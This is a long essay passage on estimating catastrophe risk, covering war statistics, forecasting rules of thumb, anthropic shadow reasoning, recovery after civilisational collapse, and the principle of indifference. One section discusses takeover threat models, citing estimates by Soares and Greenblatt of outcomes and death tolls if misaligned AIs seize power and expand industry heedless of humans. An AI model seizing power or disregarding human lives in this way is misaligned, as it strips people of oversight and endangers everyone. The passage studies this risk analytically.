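War is a useful test because people have recorded it well and have often claimed that it is declining. No war since 1945 has come close to the Second World War in size. Some scholars think this is because the world has changed for the better, while others think it is luck.

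Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, examined 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003. He tested Lewis Fry Richardson's model, in which wars break out at a constant average rate and their sizes follow a power law. The probability of a war with x battle deaths is proportional to x^(−α), and Clauset estimates α at about 1.53. Under this model, most wars are small, but a few large ones account for most of the deaths.

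Clauset shows how strange such distributions are by imagining that Americans' heights followed one, with the same average as now. About 180 million people would be only 17 centimetres tall, and one person would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Somebody walking past them in random order would see long runs of tiny people and might conclude that giants did not exist. Dangers with this kind of distribution look mild most of the time, so a dangerous world would usually produce a calm stretch, just as a safe one would.

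Clauset counts a war as large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, which puts it in the top quarter.

| Period | Large wars | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

The peaceful period in the last row could have occurred by chance. Clauset simulated history many times, keeping the dates on which wars broke out and drawing the size of each at random from the historical list. Although the simulation had no trend toward peace, 62% of the simulated histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. If large wars kept occurring at the slower post-war rate, it would take about another hundred years after 2003 for the pattern to become statistically significant by the usual standard. With no large wars at all, it would take only a few decades less. Russia's invasion of Ukraine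 already counts as one, since it has killed far more soldiers than the threshold requires.

This doesn't show that nothing has changed. A test that needs a century and a half of peace to detect an improvement will miss many real ones, and Clauset claims only that any change can't have been dramatic. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled the full range of battle deaths instead of concentrating on the largest wars, and found signs of a change, most likely around 1950. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) reports that other studies have proposed dates of the 1830s, 1910, 1965 and 1994. Dividing deaths by world population also makes a decline look more likely. Clauset objects that this assumes doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. But deaths per person is the right figure for someone who wants to know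 their own chance of dying in a war.

Discussing the results in Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset mentioned good evidence that democracy, alliances, trade and international organisations reduce the risk of war. He thought a model with information about who fights whom, and why, might shorten the wait. Norton's theory would lead us to expect this. Facts about what keeps the peace can support a prediction long before the number of quiet years can, and they also show what would end the peace.

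Clauset also used the model to estimate the wait for a war with a billion battle deaths. The median is 1,339 years, though he doesn't offer this as a forecast. Applied to the past, the same calculation suggests that such a war should probably have happened at some point in human history. None did, so wars before the nineteenth century must have followed different rules. If so, two centuries of stable statistics don't guarantee that the same rules apply over longer periods.

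The record of worldwide horrors that the optimist relies on is harder to interpret than the record of wars. Clauset had data on 95 wars and still couldn't tell a real improvement from luck. Nobody has a list of such horrors, so nobody can estimate how often they happen or tell whether they are becoming more or less frequent.

### Advice that never changes

People also defend the normal-world prior as a rule of thumb, because predictions that things will carry on as before are usually right. The blogger Scott Alexander discusses such rules in "Heuristics That Almost Always Work", which Zvi Mowshowitz's *Rock is Strong* quotes at length and answers.

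In one of Alexander's stories, a queen rules an island with a volcano that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some of her volcanologists study the lava and occasionally raise the alarm. Others belong to a cult and secretly consult a rock carved with the words "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING". The cultists are almost always right, so they win promotion. After 500 years they are the only advisers left, and then the volcano erupts and kills everyone.

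The chance of at least one eruption in 500 years is 1 − 0.999^500, or 39%, so the cult has a 61% chance of never making a mistake in that time. But its advice is worthless, because the cultists would say the same thing whether or not an eruption was coming. Hearing from them should not change the queen's estimate of 1 in 1,000.

Suppose the honest volcanologists raise the alarm in half of the years with an eruption and in 2% of the others. An alarm then raises the chance of an eruption from 0.1% to about 2.4%, and silence lowers it to about 0.05%. This information is useful, but in 500 years the volcanologists would raise about ten false alarms and probably no correct one, so anybody who only counted mistakes would prefer the cult.

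If no evidence could change a normal-world prior, it would be like the rock, and we could learn nothing about the next case from its good record. Alexander also warns that agreement can create false confidence. Someone who is 99.9% sure that nothing will happen may rise to 99.999% after hearing several experts agree, but if the experts all relied on the same rule of thumb, that person should have stayed at 99.9%. Most people's expectation of a normal future is weak evidence for the same reason, since many of them probably haven't looked into it.

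Mowshowitz thinks Alexander makes the rock look better than it is. He doubts that many such rules are right 99.9% of the time, and he points out that "nothing ever changes" is hard to apply. Some country or other often slides into dictatorship, so it isn't obvious whether the rule implies that any sizeable country will do so within ten years. He also blames the queen, who punished false alarms and so got advisers who gave none. He thinks she should have become suspicious when too many years passed without a warning. Still, he imagines the best forecaster keeping such a rock on the desk as a reminder not to get carried away.

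Mowshowitz also expects the first real surprise to ruin the score of anyone who always predicts no change. Whether it does depends on the scoring rule. Forecasting contests often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. Suppose only one of 1,000 questions has a surprising outcome.

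| Answer to every question | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.001000 |
| 0.1% | 0.000999 |
| 5% | 0.003400 |

When surprises are rare, a forecaster who always answers 0% does almost as well as one who knows the true frequency, and far better than one who worries a little about everything. Predicting that nothing will change should therefore beat most other forecasts. A logarithmic score, however, would give that forecaster an infinite penalty if an event they had rated at 0% happened.

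Brier scores also ignore what is at stake. If an event has a 2% chance, answering 0% worsens the expected score by only 0.0004. In the invented table in the first section, a 2% chance of a horror lowered the expected value of the future by 0.20, more than a fifth of what it would otherwise have been. A person could therefore win forecasting contests for decades while habitually ignoring the most important part of the distribution. Similarly, Mowshowitz thinks a town may be better off ignoring vague hurricane warnings, but says the calculation looks very different if the hurricane stands for something that kills everyone.

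### Disasters that leave no witnesses

The record used so far is necessarily incomplete, because nobody could find a disaster in their own past that had killed everyone. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom call the missing part the anthropic shadow, and argue that it makes us systematically underestimate the frequency of events that can destroy all observers. An earlier paper, *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), proposed an "anthropic overconfidence parameter" to measure the effect.

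Ćirković and colleagues use supervolcanoes as an example. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an eruption in each period, and humanity has only a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 100 worlds, 50 have an eruption in a given period, and humanity survives in 5 of them. Together with the 50 worlds that had no eruption, that leaves 55 worlds with people in them. Only 5 of those 55 had an eruption, so survivors who estimated the risk from their own past would put it at about 9%, too low by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero, which is why Ćirković and colleagues say that we should have no confidence in historical estimates for events certain to wipe out humanity.

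The physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom had applied similar reasoning to the cosmos. They argued that if intelligent observers take at least 4.6 billion years to evolve, the Earth's survival for that long doesn't rule out a sterilising disaster every thousand years in a typical part of the universe, because anyone asking the question has to be on a planet that happened to escape. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* they proposed a way to put an upper limit on the risk that was meant to avoid this problem.

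This reasoning probably contains a mistake. If it were right, humanity's long survival would be poor evidence of safety, which would badly damage the optimist's case. Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the reasoning counts one effect of survival and leaves out another. Survivors should expect to see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but their survival is also strong evidence that the true rate is low, and the two effects cancel.

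Suppose, for example, that we have survived eleven periods and found one supervolcanic eruption in the record. We want to compare a violent world, where the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2, with a calm world, where it is 1 in 11.

| Evidence | Probability in the violent world | Probability in the calm world |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 10% |
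| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% |

The second row shows the anthropic shadow. Among survivors, a record with a single eruption is nearly four times as probable in the violent world. But survival is about 280 times as probable in the calm one, so the evidence as a whole favours the calm world by 72 to 1. One head in eleven coin tosses would favour a 1 in 11 chance of heads over a fair coin by the same ratio. The deadliness of the eruptions doesn't affect this ratio, because the chance of surviving a single eruption is 10% in both worlds.

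The idea of a shadow gets much of its appeal from an analogy with fishing. Someone who uses a net with six-inch holes and catches only big fish has learned nothing about the number of small ones. Thomas replies that what she can learn depends on how she came to have the net. If she knows that somebody designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes are evidence that there are no small fish. In the same way, the survival of people who can study the record is part of the evidence about how dangerous the world has been.

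Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth from a planet where life faces no risk of extinction. She would have existed whatever happened here, so no anthropic shadow affects her evidence, and she should conclude from our survival that fatal eruptions are rare. People on Earth have the same evidence about eruptions, except that they know they are the humans and not the Martian, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change their estimate. He admits that some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world, including those behind the doomsday argument, would complicate the comparison. But on those theories, even judging whether a coin is biased could depend on how the tosses affect population size, and it is hard to believe that it should.

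Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether the anthropic shadow would change their limits on the extinction rate. They assumed that our species had to pass some further step, such as language or science, before anyone could ask about extinction, and they tried several models of when it happened. In the simplest, the limits changed by less than a factor of two. If extinction had been very likely, most of the few lineages that reached the step would have done so early, and would have short histories. Only models in which early success was almost impossible made the long record uninformative. Thomas thinks even these corrections are unnecessary, because the probability of having both survived this long and reached the step is the original probability of survival multiplied by a factor that doesn't depend on the extinction rate, which leaves the limits unchanged.

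*SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* rejects the argument, common in conversation, that our survival of the Cold War proves nothing. The argument is that even if humanity destroyed itself in the 1960s in 99% of possible worlds, we would still find ourselves in one where it hadn't. But suppose the yearly chance of a war that killed everyone was either 10% or 0.1%. The chance of getting through 45 years would have been under 1% in the first case and about 96% in the second, so survival favours the lower figure by about 110 to 1. Besides, anthropic shadow covers only events that leave nobody alive, and most nuclear wars would probably have left some survivors.

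That restriction matters even more for horrors. A future of lasting misery contains people, or at least beings who can suffer, and they would know what had happened to them unless they were unable to study their past. If a permanent worldwide horror had begun a thousand years ago, we would be living in it. The pessimist therefore can't use the shadow to argue that such horrors are common but invisible. Their absence from history is evidence that they are uncommon, even if Ćirković and colleagues are right about extinction.

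The strength of this evidence again depends on the reference class and the facts behind it. Five thousand years of written history without a worldwide horror would, by Laplace's rule, give a 2% chance of one in the next century. An optimist could expect a tolerable century at those odds, but a pessimist would still have reason to worry. To justify a much lower estimate, we would need to know what has prevented such horrors and whether it will last, because for most of those five thousand years no ruler could have reached more than a fraction of humanity.

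A great many individuals have lived lives, under slavery or torture, that were probably worse than being dead. If we expect farms and families in the future because they existed in the past, we should expect more lives like these for the same reason.

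## What to expect once a catastrophe has happened

An uneventful past supports the normal-world prior, but survivors of a catastrophe no longer have an uneventful past. The catastrophe is evidence against the prior to the extent that a normal world would have been unlikely to produce it.

Suppose someone is 95% confident that they live in a stable world, where the chance of a catastrophe is 1% per century. They think there is a 5% chance that they live in a fragile world, where it is 30% per century. Suppose also that a catastrophe then happens.

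| World | Belief before | Chance of a catastrophe | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 95% | 1% | 0.95% | 39% |
| Fragile | 5% | 30% | 1.50% | 61% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. A single catastrophe turns great confidence that the world is stable into a belief that it probably isn't. The chance of a catastrophe in the next century, averaged over both worlds, rises from 2.45% to about 19%.

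Survivors would need ten quiet centuries to return to 95% confidence that their world is stable. The catastrophe divided the odds of stability by 30, and each quiet century multiplies them by only about 1.4, because such a century has a 99% chance in the stable world and a 70% chance in the fragile one.

Someone who started out 99.9% confident would still be 97% confident after the catastrophe. But a long record without catastrophes can justify that much initial confidence only for dangers that have existed as long as the record.

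An optimist can reply that the example treats all catastrophes alike. Survivors who know what happened should ask how likely that particular event was in each kind of world. An asteroid impact is about as likely in a fragile world as in a stable one, so their confidence that the world is stable would stay at 95%. A war that began with a faulty radar might be three times as likely in a fragile world, which would lower their confidence to 86%.

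The reply is sound but easy to overuse, because after nearly every disaster someone can name a particular cause. The First World War followed an assassination in Sarajevo, where the victim's driver took a wrong turn and stopped near the gunman. That accident would not happen again, but the alliances and mobilisation plans that turned one murder into a European war were lasting features of the world in 1914. Survivors therefore need to know why nobody contained the catastrophe as well as what set it off. Even an asteroid strike can be evidence that the world was fragile if most of the deaths came later, when governments stopped exporting food.

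Surviving a catastrophe is some evidence for optimism, even though its occurrence is a bad sign. Jehn (2024) describes research on population declines in early societies. Most recoveries took 100 to 500 years, and the longest downturn lasted 2,000. The best predictor of recovery time was how often a society had suffered such declines before, and societies that had suffered more of them tended to recover faster. So a world that is bad at avoiding disasters can still be good at recovering from them. But Jehn concludes that modern civilisation may recover more slowly because it has had little practice. The recovery times in this research also leave out any society that never recovered.

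### What there is to go back to

*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) describes four paths civilisation could take. It could stay broadly as it is, suffer serious harm from one or more catastrophes, change course because of radical new technology, or expand into space. The paths can overlap, since a new technology might lead to a catastrophe or to expansion.

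Baum and colleagues think the first path, in which the status quo continues, is unlikely to last into the distant future, especially because of slow astronomical changes. For example, the Sun is gradually getting brighter and will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. This doubt concerns millions or billions of years, so it is compatible with expecting the next century to be ordinary. They would count any of the United Nations' main population projections for 2100, from about 9.5 to 13.5 billion people, as a continuation of the status quo.

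Baum and colleagues found the status quo hard to define, because it could mean that the state of the world stays the same or that its trends do. An economy that grew by a steady 2% a year for a thousand years would keep the same trend but end up about 400 million times its original size. Their paper also points out that some forecasts of environmental catastrophe and some forecasts of transformative AI simply extrapolate current trends. An optimist who expects trends to continue may therefore be predicting a radical change in the state of the world. Baum and colleagues settle on a definition under which the important features of civilisation stay broadly recognisable to people today.

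Recovery after a catastrophe can mean regaining the earlier population, technology or working institutions, or returning to values at least as decent as today's. Hiroshima is a hopeful example. The atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people there in 1945, but a limited rail service was running within days, and the population was back to its earlier level in about a decade. Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan, though, and a worldwide catastrophe would leave no undamaged country to send help.

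### Whether people and technology would recover

The evidence is most encouraging about whether humanity would survive at all. Luisa Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, judged how likely each of three hypothetical catastrophes was to cause human extinction within about a generation.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction |
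|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | No major damage to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage and severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage and temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only when the population falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. A group of 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes might be enough to repopulate the Earth. Survivors could also live on food left in shops and stores for perhaps a year to a decade while they learned to farm, fish or hunt.

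Much of the argument depends on survivors being scattered. If n groups each have a probability q of dying out, and their fates are independent, the chance that all die out is qⁿ. Rodriguez applies this to 8 million survivors, assuming very pessimistically that each group has a 99% chance of dying out.

| Size of each group | Number of groups | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 800 | About 1 in 3,000 |
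| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 8 | 92% |

The risk looks worse in the lower rows because there are fewer groups. But the assumption is also harder to believe there, since almost everyone in a group of a million would have to fail to find food or die in some disaster.

The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that the groups' fates are independent, and Rodriguez says that any correlation between them would make the true risk higher. If there were a 5% chance of something that killed every group at once, the risk of extinction would be at least 5% however many groups there were. There is reason to expect a lower figure, because catastrophes rarely have the same effects everywhere. A nuclear winter, for example, might ruin farming across the Northern Hemisphere but spare parts of the Southern.

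Historical evidence is mixed on whether survivors could feed themselves. Humans lived without industry for most of their existence. But the men of the Franklin expedition, stranded in the Arctic with plenty of equipment, died because they didn't know how to hunt in a place where Inuit had lived for generations. Rodriguez answers that between one and two billion people today are probably subsistence farmers, and expects at least a tenth of them to keep the land and tools they need.

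These estimates are much more comforting about the survival of the species than about the fate of individual people. In the mildest case, Rodriguez expects essential systems to keep working in at least some regions. But if food, water and power systems failed everywhere, only several tens of millions of the four billion initial survivors would live on indefinitely. If that number were 40 million, 99% of the initial survivors would die, so we can't infer from humanity's resilience that life after a collapse would be tolerable.

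The population would take longer to recover. If every woman raised four children to adulthood, the population would double each generation, and one billion people could become eight billion in three generations. At the growth rates of the late Middle Ages, the same growth would take about 2,000 years. Survivors might not want large families. People in rich countries now have few children, and that habit could persist in a poorer world, at least for a while. The world would probably be different as a result, but a smaller population wouldn't necessarily make it worse.

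Rebuilding technology would be easier in some ways than developing it the first time. If 99% of people died, about 80 million would remain, roughly as many as were alive in 2500 BC, but they would have books, tools, machines to copy and proof that things like vaccines are possible. They would also face problems that earlier people did not. Miners have already taken much of the coal that is easy to reach, and survivors who had a manual for a power station might still not know how to run one.

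In later work on whether technology would recover, Rodriguez singles out extreme and lasting climate change as a danger. Temperatures would take hundreds of thousands of years to return to present levels, so if the warming made farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, humanity might stagnate for millennia.

### Whether institutions and values would recover

The Black Death, for example, had both good and bad effects on European society. It killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans in the fourteenth century, and the population took about two centuries to recover. Labour became scarce, so many surviving workers in western Europe could demand higher wages, and serfdom there later declined. English landowners responded with a 1351 law meant to hold wages at their old level. In much of eastern Europe, lords later tied peasants more tightly to the land. During the plague,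 people who blamed Jews for it murdered thousands of them.

By most measures, Europe recovered well. It kept its writing, churches and governments, and technology soon continued to advance. But nobody could have predicted from the death toll alone whether the survivors' grandchildren would be freer or less free. Much depended on who held power and whether peasants had anywhere else to go.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, thinks a worldwide collapse would be unlikely to lead to extinction or a permanent failure to recover, though he does not rule out either. He thinks it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world, since they might be much worse than today's.

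In an online discussion of this question, participants imagined 100 worlds like ours in which 90% of people die and technology later recovers completely. They estimated how many would have worse, similar or better values in the long run.

| Worse | Similar | Better |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 69 | 30 | 1 |
| 45 | Not separated | 55 |
| 33 | 33 | 33 |

There are only four guesses, and the person behind the last row admitted to having almost no idea and also suggested a 50–50 split, so the reasoning behind the guesses is more useful than the numbers. One argument for better values assumes that ours are about average for a civilisation at our level of technology. Survivors would start with more humane ideas than people had in 1000 BC, so they should end up with better values than we did. The opposing argument is that we have been lucky. Most past societies had much worse values, and a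 worldwide dictatorship or a theocracy could easily have ended up in control of modern technology. After a collapse that destroyed schools and literacy, the outcome would depend on luck again.

A critic in the same discussion saw no good reason to think that our history has gone better than most, since other empires might have produced a more equal economy or started improving the world sooner. This is a fair objection to anyone who claims to know that we were lucky. But we have only one history and can't compare it with the alternatives, so we can't be confident that we weren't lucky either.

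Optimists often defend the present by comparing it with a past full of slavery, famine and absolute rulers. This comparison makes it harder to be optimistic about what follows a catastrophe, because the more exceptional the present is, the more a society stands to lose by starting again from an earlier point. Optimists can reply that wealth and trade reliably lead to decent values, or that enough of our culture would survive to keep society from starting again. Both replies are plausible, but the second becomes less plausible as the catastrophe gets worse.

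Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, reaches no firm conclusion about how near-extinction would change the value of humanity's later expansion into space. Survivors might feel more responsible for the planet and closer to one another, or they might remember scarcity and fear each other. Anthis adds that a disaster may favour particular ideologies and groups of people. A movement that had prepared bunkers, for instance, could have an outsized influence on everything that followed. Its members would have survived because they had bunkers, which is no evidence that their values were good.

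A model in which civilisation moves between a few states makes it easier to see how these uncertainties combine. Suppose an industrial civilisation has a 60% chance of reaching lasting safety, a 30% chance of collapsing into a pre-industrial state and a 10% chance of extinction. From the pre-industrial state it has a probability r of industrialising again, and otherwise it eventually dies out. All these numbers are invented. If S is the chance that an industrial civilisation eventually reaches safety, then

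S = 0.6 + 0.3 × r × S, so S = 0.6 / (1 − 0.3r).

For a civilisation that has just collapsed, the chance is r × S.

| Chance of industrialising again | Safety, starting from industry | Safety, starting from collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 74% |
| 50% | 71% | 35% |

A collapse hardly lowers the chance of eventual safety if industry is easy to rebuild, but halves it if rebuilding has only a 50% chance of success. In both cases, the model probably overestimates the chance of safety after a collapse, because it assumes that every new attempt has the same odds as the first. By the reasoning at the start of this section, a collapse is evidence that the chance of collapsing was higher than 30%.

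The model also counts safety as good, though a tyranny can be safe too. Suppose that one in ten civilisations that reach safety without a collapse are permanent tyrannies, compared with one in five that reach it after a collapse. With a 90% chance of rebuilding industry, the overall probability of permanent tyranny is about 10% before the collapse and 15% after it. So a collapse can make permanent tyranny more likely even though it makes reaching safety less likely. A good future is still the most likely outcome after a collapse, but its probability falls from 72% to about 59%.

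### What to expect if people lose control to AI

In all the recoveries discussed so far, people are still in charge of what they rebuild. A permanent loss of control to AI is different, because nobody could correct a bad result later. The usual fear is of a misaligned superintelligence, an AI that is far more capable than any human and pursues goals its makers would not want.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about the dangers of advanced AI, worked with Rob Bensinger on a scale of seven outcomes for the part of the universe that a civilisation from Earth could ever reach.

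| Outcome | How good it is |
|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the value that was possible |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as a universe full of splendid, merely human civilisations |
| Pretty good | At least as good as a universe full of people like the fairly happy ones of 2022 |
| Conscious meh | Worse than that but no worse than empty, with a lot of conscious experience |
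| Unconscious meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than empty |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible |

The last two outcomes are horrors in the sense used here. Soares estimated the probability of each outcome in four scenarios. He calls these estimates rough, unstable and off-the-cuff, and he did not use a quantitative model to make them.

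In the first scenario, humans build a superintelligence and solve every problem involved in giving it the goals they would ideally want. Soares considers a strong utopia practically certain in that case, a claim that is easier to defend because the scenario assumes the hardest part is already solved.

In the second, humans carry on without ever building one. This is the closest of the four to a normal-world prior, and Soares thinks it would end badly. He gives a 50% chance that aliens would eventually overpower us, a 30% chance that misaligned AI built by aliens would, and a 20% chance that we would keep control. Intelligent life appeared fairly early in the history of the universe, so he infers that it probably evolves easily and that aliens will be expanding towards us.

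That inference depends on a long chain of guesses about cosmology. Soares also expects the nearest aliens to be more than 100 million light-years away, so the inference gives no reason to worry about the next thousand years. He thinks humans would probably do fine if nobody interfered.

In the third scenario, the universe goes to a random alien species that has solved its own alignment problem. Soares guesses that about a third of technologically advanced species fail to solve it and destroy themselves. He is unsure how good the successful ones would be by our standards, but he expects them to do far better than the AI in the fourth scenario, which humans build without successfully aligning it.

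In that last case, Soares puts about 90% on a future with little or no conscious experience. The AI would fill the reachable universe with something it happened to want, such as microscopic patterns of matter, which no one would enjoy or suffer from. He is extremely pessimistic about humanity's prospects under misaligned AI, but the outcome he considers most likely is about as good as an empty universe. Someone who shares his view has little reason for optimism, but also less reason to fear a future full of suffering.

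That confidence surprised one critic, who suggested 60% for an unconscious future, 10% for a conscious but mediocre one and 30% for a weak dystopia. Before allowing for other people's opinions, the critic would have rated the dystopia about as likely as the unconscious future. The critic worried that developers train AI to predict human behaviour, or to meet other goals that resemble human values without matching them, and that a powerful system could pursue a distorted version of such a goal to extremes. A defender of Soares's figure replied that a working conscious mind is complicated, and that far more unconscious arrangements of matter than conscious ones would satisfy a goal learned from human data.

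These estimates differ mainly about whether an empty universe would have been better, and less about whether losing control would be a disaster. If the weak dystopia has a value of −1 and the other outcomes are close to 0, the critic's figures give an expected value of about −0.3, while Soares's give one much nearer to 0. Both sets of probabilities are too uncertain to support a precise answer, but the sign of the result depends mostly on the weak dystopia row.

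In 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. He guessed that, on average, about half of the people alive at the time would die, and that the chance of human extinction would be around 25%. He called the subject very speculative and his notes low-effort.

Greenblatt's main argument is that keeping people alive would take very little of a powerful AI's resources. Such an AI might try to expand its industry as fast as possible, and without some reason to spare us it would probably kill everyone as a side effect, for example by overheating the planet. But moving people into shelters would probably delay the expansion by less than a month. He estimates that this would reduce the resources the AI could eventually reach by well under a billionth.

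A very small motive might therefore be enough. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that AIs would have one, either because they care about people slightly or because some other powerful party, such as an alien civilisation, would reward them for sparing us. He gives an 80% chance that such a motive would be enough. The chance that AIs have the motive and that it is enough is therefore 68%, which he rounds to 70%. He also gives about a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, which would help in more situations.

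| Source of deaths | Chance of extinction | Other estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| AIs that want to kill people, or do something equivalent | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

The last row assumes that industrial expansion hasn't already caused extinction. Together the three sources give about a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die on average, so the expected share of people who die is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51%.

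The strongest challenge is to the idea that an AI's slight preference for a universe with humans in it would be enough. A billionth of the resources an AI could reach might still be an entire galaxy. Someone who values peaches at five dollars and apples at five cents, and has no taste for variety, buys only peaches rather than keeping 1% of the pantry for apples. In the same way, an AI might slightly prefer to have humans in the universe and still choose the extra galaxy.

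Greenblatt answers that he means a different kind of caring, one that makes an AI willing to give up a tiny fraction of what it has, however much that is. He thinks people often care this way. Even fairly committed utilitarians probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The main dispute is whether AIs would be like people in this respect, and one human example can't settle it. AIs learn a great deal from human writing, but a preference can appear in what an AI writes without controlling what it does once it has all the power.

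Soares replies that an AI's weak preferences about humans would probably become distorted, and that an AI would be unlikely to like people best as they are now. If it did, he adds, the result would probably be bad. He also doubts that AIs would keep copies of people to trade with aliens, because that is a very specific outcome and most ways of doing it would involve what people would ordinarily call death.

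Soares reads Greenblatt as agreeing that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and leave humanity, at best, in a position like that of zoo animals. Greenblatt says that even if nobody died, humans would lose their power and the future would probably be much less good. His lower estimate of the death toll therefore does not support the premise that normal worlds stay much as they are.

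Greenblatt's estimate also doesn't measure how tolerable life would be. He counts people as dead if an AI copies their minds into a computer against their considered wishes, or changes them without informed consent in a way they would find as bad as death. He says people could also survive in a state as bad as death or worse, but he gives no probability for this.

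## How probable the horrors are

Greenblatt gives no probability for fates worse than death, which isn't unusual. People who warn about such horrors usually begin by arguing that the horrors are possible, as Yudkowsky does in *Beyond the Reach of God*. He thinks many people stop believing in God but still believe that something limits how bad things can get.

One sign of this, in his view, is the belief that large events need large causes. If Hitler's parents had conceived an hour earlier, they would have had a different child, and Yudkowsky thinks the Second World War would probably not have happened in the same way. Many people find it hard to accept that so many lives could depend on something so small. Historians can dispute the example, but no law of physics prevents a small accident from leading to an enormous atrocity. Premise 5 is therefore true, and premise 6 is true as a claim about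 natural law.

But laws that allow horrors don't make them probable. In the Game of Life, the same rules can leave a grid crowded or empty, depending on the starting pattern. To judge how probable a horror is, we have to look at the people, institutions and machines that exist now and what they are likely to do. Yudkowsky hopes that people can build "some guardrails" that physics doesn't supply. Guardrails such as independent courts and armies under civilian control make horrors less probable, but not impossible.

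The economist Bryan Caplan wrote on the economics website Econlib (2016) that imagining a nightmare is "no reason to lift a finger" without a probability. He listed five forces that have done great good so far, including industrialisation, computers and immigration, and noted that anyone can invent a story in which each ends in disaster. He asked people who fear only some of these stories why they dismiss the others. It's a fair question, but his own estimate relies on the long historical record, and one reader replied that most of that history came before anyone had the technology to destroy civilisation.

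### Why counting futures does not give their probability

Some people try to estimate how likely a terrible future is by counting possible futures. They argue that a very good future needs many things to go right, while a terrible one may need only a few to go wrong, so there are more terrible futures than good ones and a terrible one is more likely.

This argument works only if each future is about equally likely. There are far more ways to arrange letters into nonsense than into sentences, but library books contain sentences because people wrote them. Likewise, the futures we should expect depend on what produces them, and people aim at good outcomes more often than at harm.

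Someone who knows nothing about what produces the future may use the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when we have no reason to favor any of them. The principle gives the right answer for a die, but Norton's *Problems for Probability* explains that the equal probabilities are justified by physical facts, namely that we make dice as perfect cubes and roll them hard. Without such facts, the answer depends on how we divide up the outcomes.

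In one example, from an online discussion about advanced AI, a participant mocked the idea of even odds on survival by treating every possible number of humans alive afterwards as equally likely, up to the population of a civilisation spanning many galaxies. Extinction is then only one possibility among a vast number. The participant also tried giving each living person a separate 50% chance of surviving. The table uses a maximum of a trillion people for the first calculation and a present population of 8 billion for the second.

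| What someone treats as equally likely | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Humanity survives, or it doesn't | 50% |
| Any number of survivors from zero to a trillion | About 1 in a trillion |
| Each person lives, or dies, independently | 1 in a number with 2.4 billion digits |

The participant offered the last two as bad arguments, to show that the first was no better.

Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, discusses older examples. In one, John Maynard Keynes imagined a man who comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. With no other information, the chance that he is French seems to be one third. But if we group Ireland and Great Britain together as the British Isles, it seems to be one half.

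To answer the objection that one way of dividing the outcomes is more natural than the other, Norton adds a case where the two descriptions are symmetrical. A glass contains wine and water, and neither is more than twice the other. The mixture can be described by the ratio of water to wine or the ratio of wine to water, which differ only in which liquid comes first. If every ratio of water to wine between ½ and 2 is equally likely, the chance that there is more wine than water is one third. If every ratio of wine to water in that range is equally likely, the chance is two thirds.

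Norton keeps the principle but gives up the assumption that a probability can represent complete ignorance. *Should we respond to evil with indifference?* (Weatherson 2005) makes the related objection that being able to treat something as a known risk is "a cognitive achievement", yet the principle lets us do so from ignorance alone. Some philosophers still defend the principle, and *Justifying the Principle of Indifference* (Williamson 2018) offers a new argument for it. But a defender would still have to say which way of dividing the future into possibilities is right.

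The difficulty also affects Laplace's rule, which starts by treating every yearly probability as equally likely and gave a 2% chance per century of a worldwide horror after five thousand years without one. If every order of magnitude from one in a billion up to certainty is treated as equally likely instead, the same five thousand years give a chance of about 0.17% per century. The first estimate is about twelve times the second, although both starting points are attempts to assume nothing.

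Neither side can therefore use ignorance to support its default. An optimist might divide the future into five equally likely outcomes (wonderful, good, mediocre, poor and horrific) and conclude that there is an 80% chance of avoiding horror. A pessimist who knows exactly the same things about the world might give equal odds to ordinary life and each of five kinds of horror, and conclude that there is an 83% chance of suffering one.

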